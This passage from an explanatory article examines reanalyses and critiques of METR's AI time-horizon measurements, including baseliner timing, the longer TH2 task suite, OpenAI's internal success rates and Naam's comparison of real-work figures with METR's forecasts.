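Nguyen and Fithian checked their approach by fitting it to some task families and predicting the results on others. On all 12 measures of accuracy, their two versions did better than a logistic curve with a shared slope. The gain came mainly from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and the estimates for some of these models moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the spline does little to settle Opus 4.6's time horizon.

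The flat region does not remove the exponential trend either. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's plot, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's straight-line method seems to track ability well even where its figures in minutes are wrong, so the flat region cannot account for the recent acceleration.

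Plotting ability alone would avoid the conversion problem. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But that score has no everyday meaning, whereas most readers can picture a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the roughly straight relationship may not hold for tasks longer than those in TH1.1, where another flat or steep region could appear.

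### What the reanalyses imply for levels and slope

At least one correction raises the estimates. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed human attempts that METR leaves out of its task lengths, time horizons rose by 28 to 47%, about as much as the corrections in METR's March note reduced them. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

The 80% time horizons are even less settled. METR's alternative curves mostly raised them, but Moss (2026) used a different statistical model in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and concluded that METR's figures were about ten times too high. A figure such as "70 minutes at 80% reliability" is therefore a poor guide to which tasks someone can safely delegate.

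In ErnestScribbler's check, the slope changed much less than the levels. Nguyen and Fithian's method likewise changed individual estimates substantially but gave no reason to doubt exponential growth. Neither analysis, however, tested a different set of tasks. METR's switch from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, a larger change than any of ErnestScribbler's variations produced.

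The recent growth rate is also less certain than the long-run rate. The TH1.1 estimates from o3 to Opus 4.6 imply a doubling time of about 115 days, but applying METR's noise correction to Opus 4.6 alone would lengthen it to about 155 days.

Even a well-measured slope describes only past growth. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the TH1.1 data. They fit about equally well, but their forecasts diverged sharply. Better statistics cannot distinguish between them without results from longer tasks, which METR did not have until Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 in November 2026.

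## Longer tasks, judgment and real work

Longer tasks can extend METR's measurements, but they cannot show whether time horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with complete instructions, and code scores the results. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged five ways their tasks differ from real ones. Tasks that code can score are seldom open-ended and seldom require value judgments. None of METR's tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the solver changes it.

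Kwa and colleagues rated every task that takes people at least a minute on 16 "messiness" factors and compared the messier half with the rest. Models did worse on the messier half, where none succeeded more than 30% of the time, but success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves. The comparison covers only a narrow range of messiness, because code graded the models' work on even the messiest tasks.

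In follow-up work, agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A program can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard for colleagues to maintain, so an agent that passes a two-hour task may save its user much less than two hours.

When the instructions are exact, agents can also do better than their time horizons suggest. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game to a new platform. Each project would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people had expected.

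### Witkin's case against the graph

The human times behind the time horizons are also in dispute. Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, is about the baseliners, the people METR timed on the tasks. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional contacts, and he calculates that they made only about three successful attempts per task. He also argues that METR should have made its results on messier tasks the headline finding.

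METR also paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so Witkin argues that they earned more by working slowly. Bonuses weaken this objection, because the fastest baseliner on a task received the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. On a task that averages four hours, someone paid $75 an hour could earn another $75 by taking an extra hour, but would risk losing a $300 bonus. The extra hour would raise their expected earnings only if it cut their chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. The bonus therefore gave baseliners a reason to hurry only if they thought they could win it.

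Witkin's better evidence comes from METR's own review of 50 screen recordings. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. He also cites METR's experiment in which contractors were far slower than a project's maintainers. He argues that if a five-hour task would take a suitable expert only one hour, a five-hour time horizon exaggerates how much engineering labor a model can replace.

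METR agrees that its task lengths probably overestimate how long experts would take. But the AI agents' success in that experiment tracked the contractors' times, so those times may be the better guide to what a model can do, while maintainers' times may be the better guide to how much work it saves.

METR usually argues that an error shared by all tasks leaves the doubling time unchanged. Witkin replies that the errors are probably not shared equally, because expertise may shorten long tasks more than short ones. If experts took as long as baseliners on one-minute tasks but only a fifth as long on ten-hour tasks, with the gap widening steadily in between, the range from one minute to ten hours would shrink from 9.2 doublings to 6.9. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 276.

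Witkin also expects the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's confidence intervals leave out, to be enormous. ErnestScribbler found that this uncertainty had a modest effect on the intervals but could not test for an error that grows with task length, so that part of Witkin's objection remains unanswered.

He also suspects that models have memorized answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could identify in the 2025 suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR's later test without public tasks suggests that the effect is small for most models.

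Witkin concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". One reader replied that it clearly contains some information, and that critics should predict how far its results will generalize. The reader noted that some commentators had expected the exponential trend to hold only in software. METR then found similar trends in other domains, although the time horizons differed.

### The longer suite of November 2026

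After TH1.1 became saturated, METR had to assess some new models without a time horizon. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on an exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

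On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2, which adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in TH1.1, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

Across TH1.1 and TH2 together, time horizons double every 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months:

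2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Time horizons therefore grow about 10-fold a year, with an interval from about 5-fold to 50-fold. That interval excludes the 207-day trend (3.4-fold a year) but includes the 131-day doubling time from TH1.1, so the new results support the faster trend of recent years without showing that progress has sped up again.

Most of TH2's human times are estimates, as Faisal notes. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be expensive, and many might not finish. But errors in the estimates greatly affect how much recent progress METR measures. The rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a 40-hour work week is only 1.7 doublings. If METR had estimated the long tasks to be twice their true length, more than half of that rise would disappear.

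A simple extrapolation of the trend from 40-hour tasks in November 2026 reaches 200-hour tasks, or five work weeks, in July 2027, after 2.3 doublings. Using the low or high end of the interval for the doubling time would move the date to April or November 2027. An error in the starting point matters less, since a twofold overestimate would delay the date by only 3.6 months. The extrapolation also assumes that progress will be equally fast on every kind of long task, but models did worse on the costlier ones.

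### Tasks that need judgment

Progress may not be equally fast on all kinds of work. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately, but less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

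METR therefore included tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

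Models have still improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated their work "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Evidently, a design can clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would use. With only a few such tasks, METR cannot fit a trend comparable to the one for time horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

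The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

Epoch AI found similar problems when it tested six recent models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

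### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies can also measure how often models complete the work their employees give them. In a blog post on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated that models' success rate without human help on two-to-four-hour tasks from its own research rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on the tasks in METR's original suite.

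The October figure implies a time horizon of somewhat over two hours on OpenAI's own work, if success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks. This is far below GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon of a work week on METR's suite.

The rate of improvement is much closer to METR's. With a slope β of about 0.65, between those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, a rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to a fivefold increase in time horizon. Over seven months, that is a doubling about every three months. The calculation assumes that employees gave the models similar work in March and October. The true increase was larger if they assigned harder tasks as the models improved, and smaller if they learned to choose tasks that suited the models.

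### Naam's comparison

The writer and investor Ramez Naam reads the company data as evidence against METR's trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% time horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with figures extrapolated from METR's results and with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people. According to Faisal, Naam's real-work figures are 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

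| Source of the forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's real-work figure | Ratio to Google's real-work figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR extrapolation for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| METR extrapolation for the best model on September 1 | 133 | 177 |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest test of METR's measure because they compare results for the same models. The ratios in the last row also include the gap between these models and the best one available.

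Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into his METR figures, so they are not measurements. Models with similar index scores can differ at real work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have roughly the same index score, but Hong found that Astra scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own tasks.

The conversion probably explains only a small part of the gap. A ratio of 33 relative to a baseline of 16 minutes implies an 80% time horizon of almost nine hours. If a model has a time horizon of 40 hours and a slope between those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, its 80% time horizon is about four to seven hours. That would lower the ratio for OpenAI to between 15 and 27, assuming the model resembles GPT-6 Astra.

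Whose time is used to measure task length could matter more. METR's task lengths are based on how long people new to a project take. If OpenAI's are based on how long its own employees would take, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18, which would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. METR's small experiment may not apply to OpenAI's research, but it shows that a large ratio doesn't necessarily mean that models fail at tasks they could do in METR's suite.

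Some of the tasks employees delegate may also be impossible, perhaps because the model lacks access to data it needs. Impossible tasks lower the 80% time horizon far more than the 50% one. If 10% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.65, its 80% time horizon falls by about two thirds and its 50% time horizon by less than a third. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no model can reach 80%.

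Employees can bias the success rate upward by handing over routine work they expect the model to finish, or downward by turning to it when they are stuck themselves. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it has to decide in advance which tasks to include. Naam argues that automatic scoring has biased that choice toward clear-cut problems that lack the messiness of real work, even within computer science.

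He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. METR's latest doubling time gives growth of about 2.2-fold over four months, so the gap would not have tripled by October even if OpenAI's figure had stayed flat. At least part of the widening must come from forecasts that rise faster than METR's trend or from a fall in the real-work figure. The rise from 23% to 46% also suggests rapid progress at lower reliability, though it covers a longer period.

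Naam responds to critics in an addendum that covers the choice of index, impossible tasks and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. He cannot make the same comparison for Anthropic because it has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete on how much they disclose. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.
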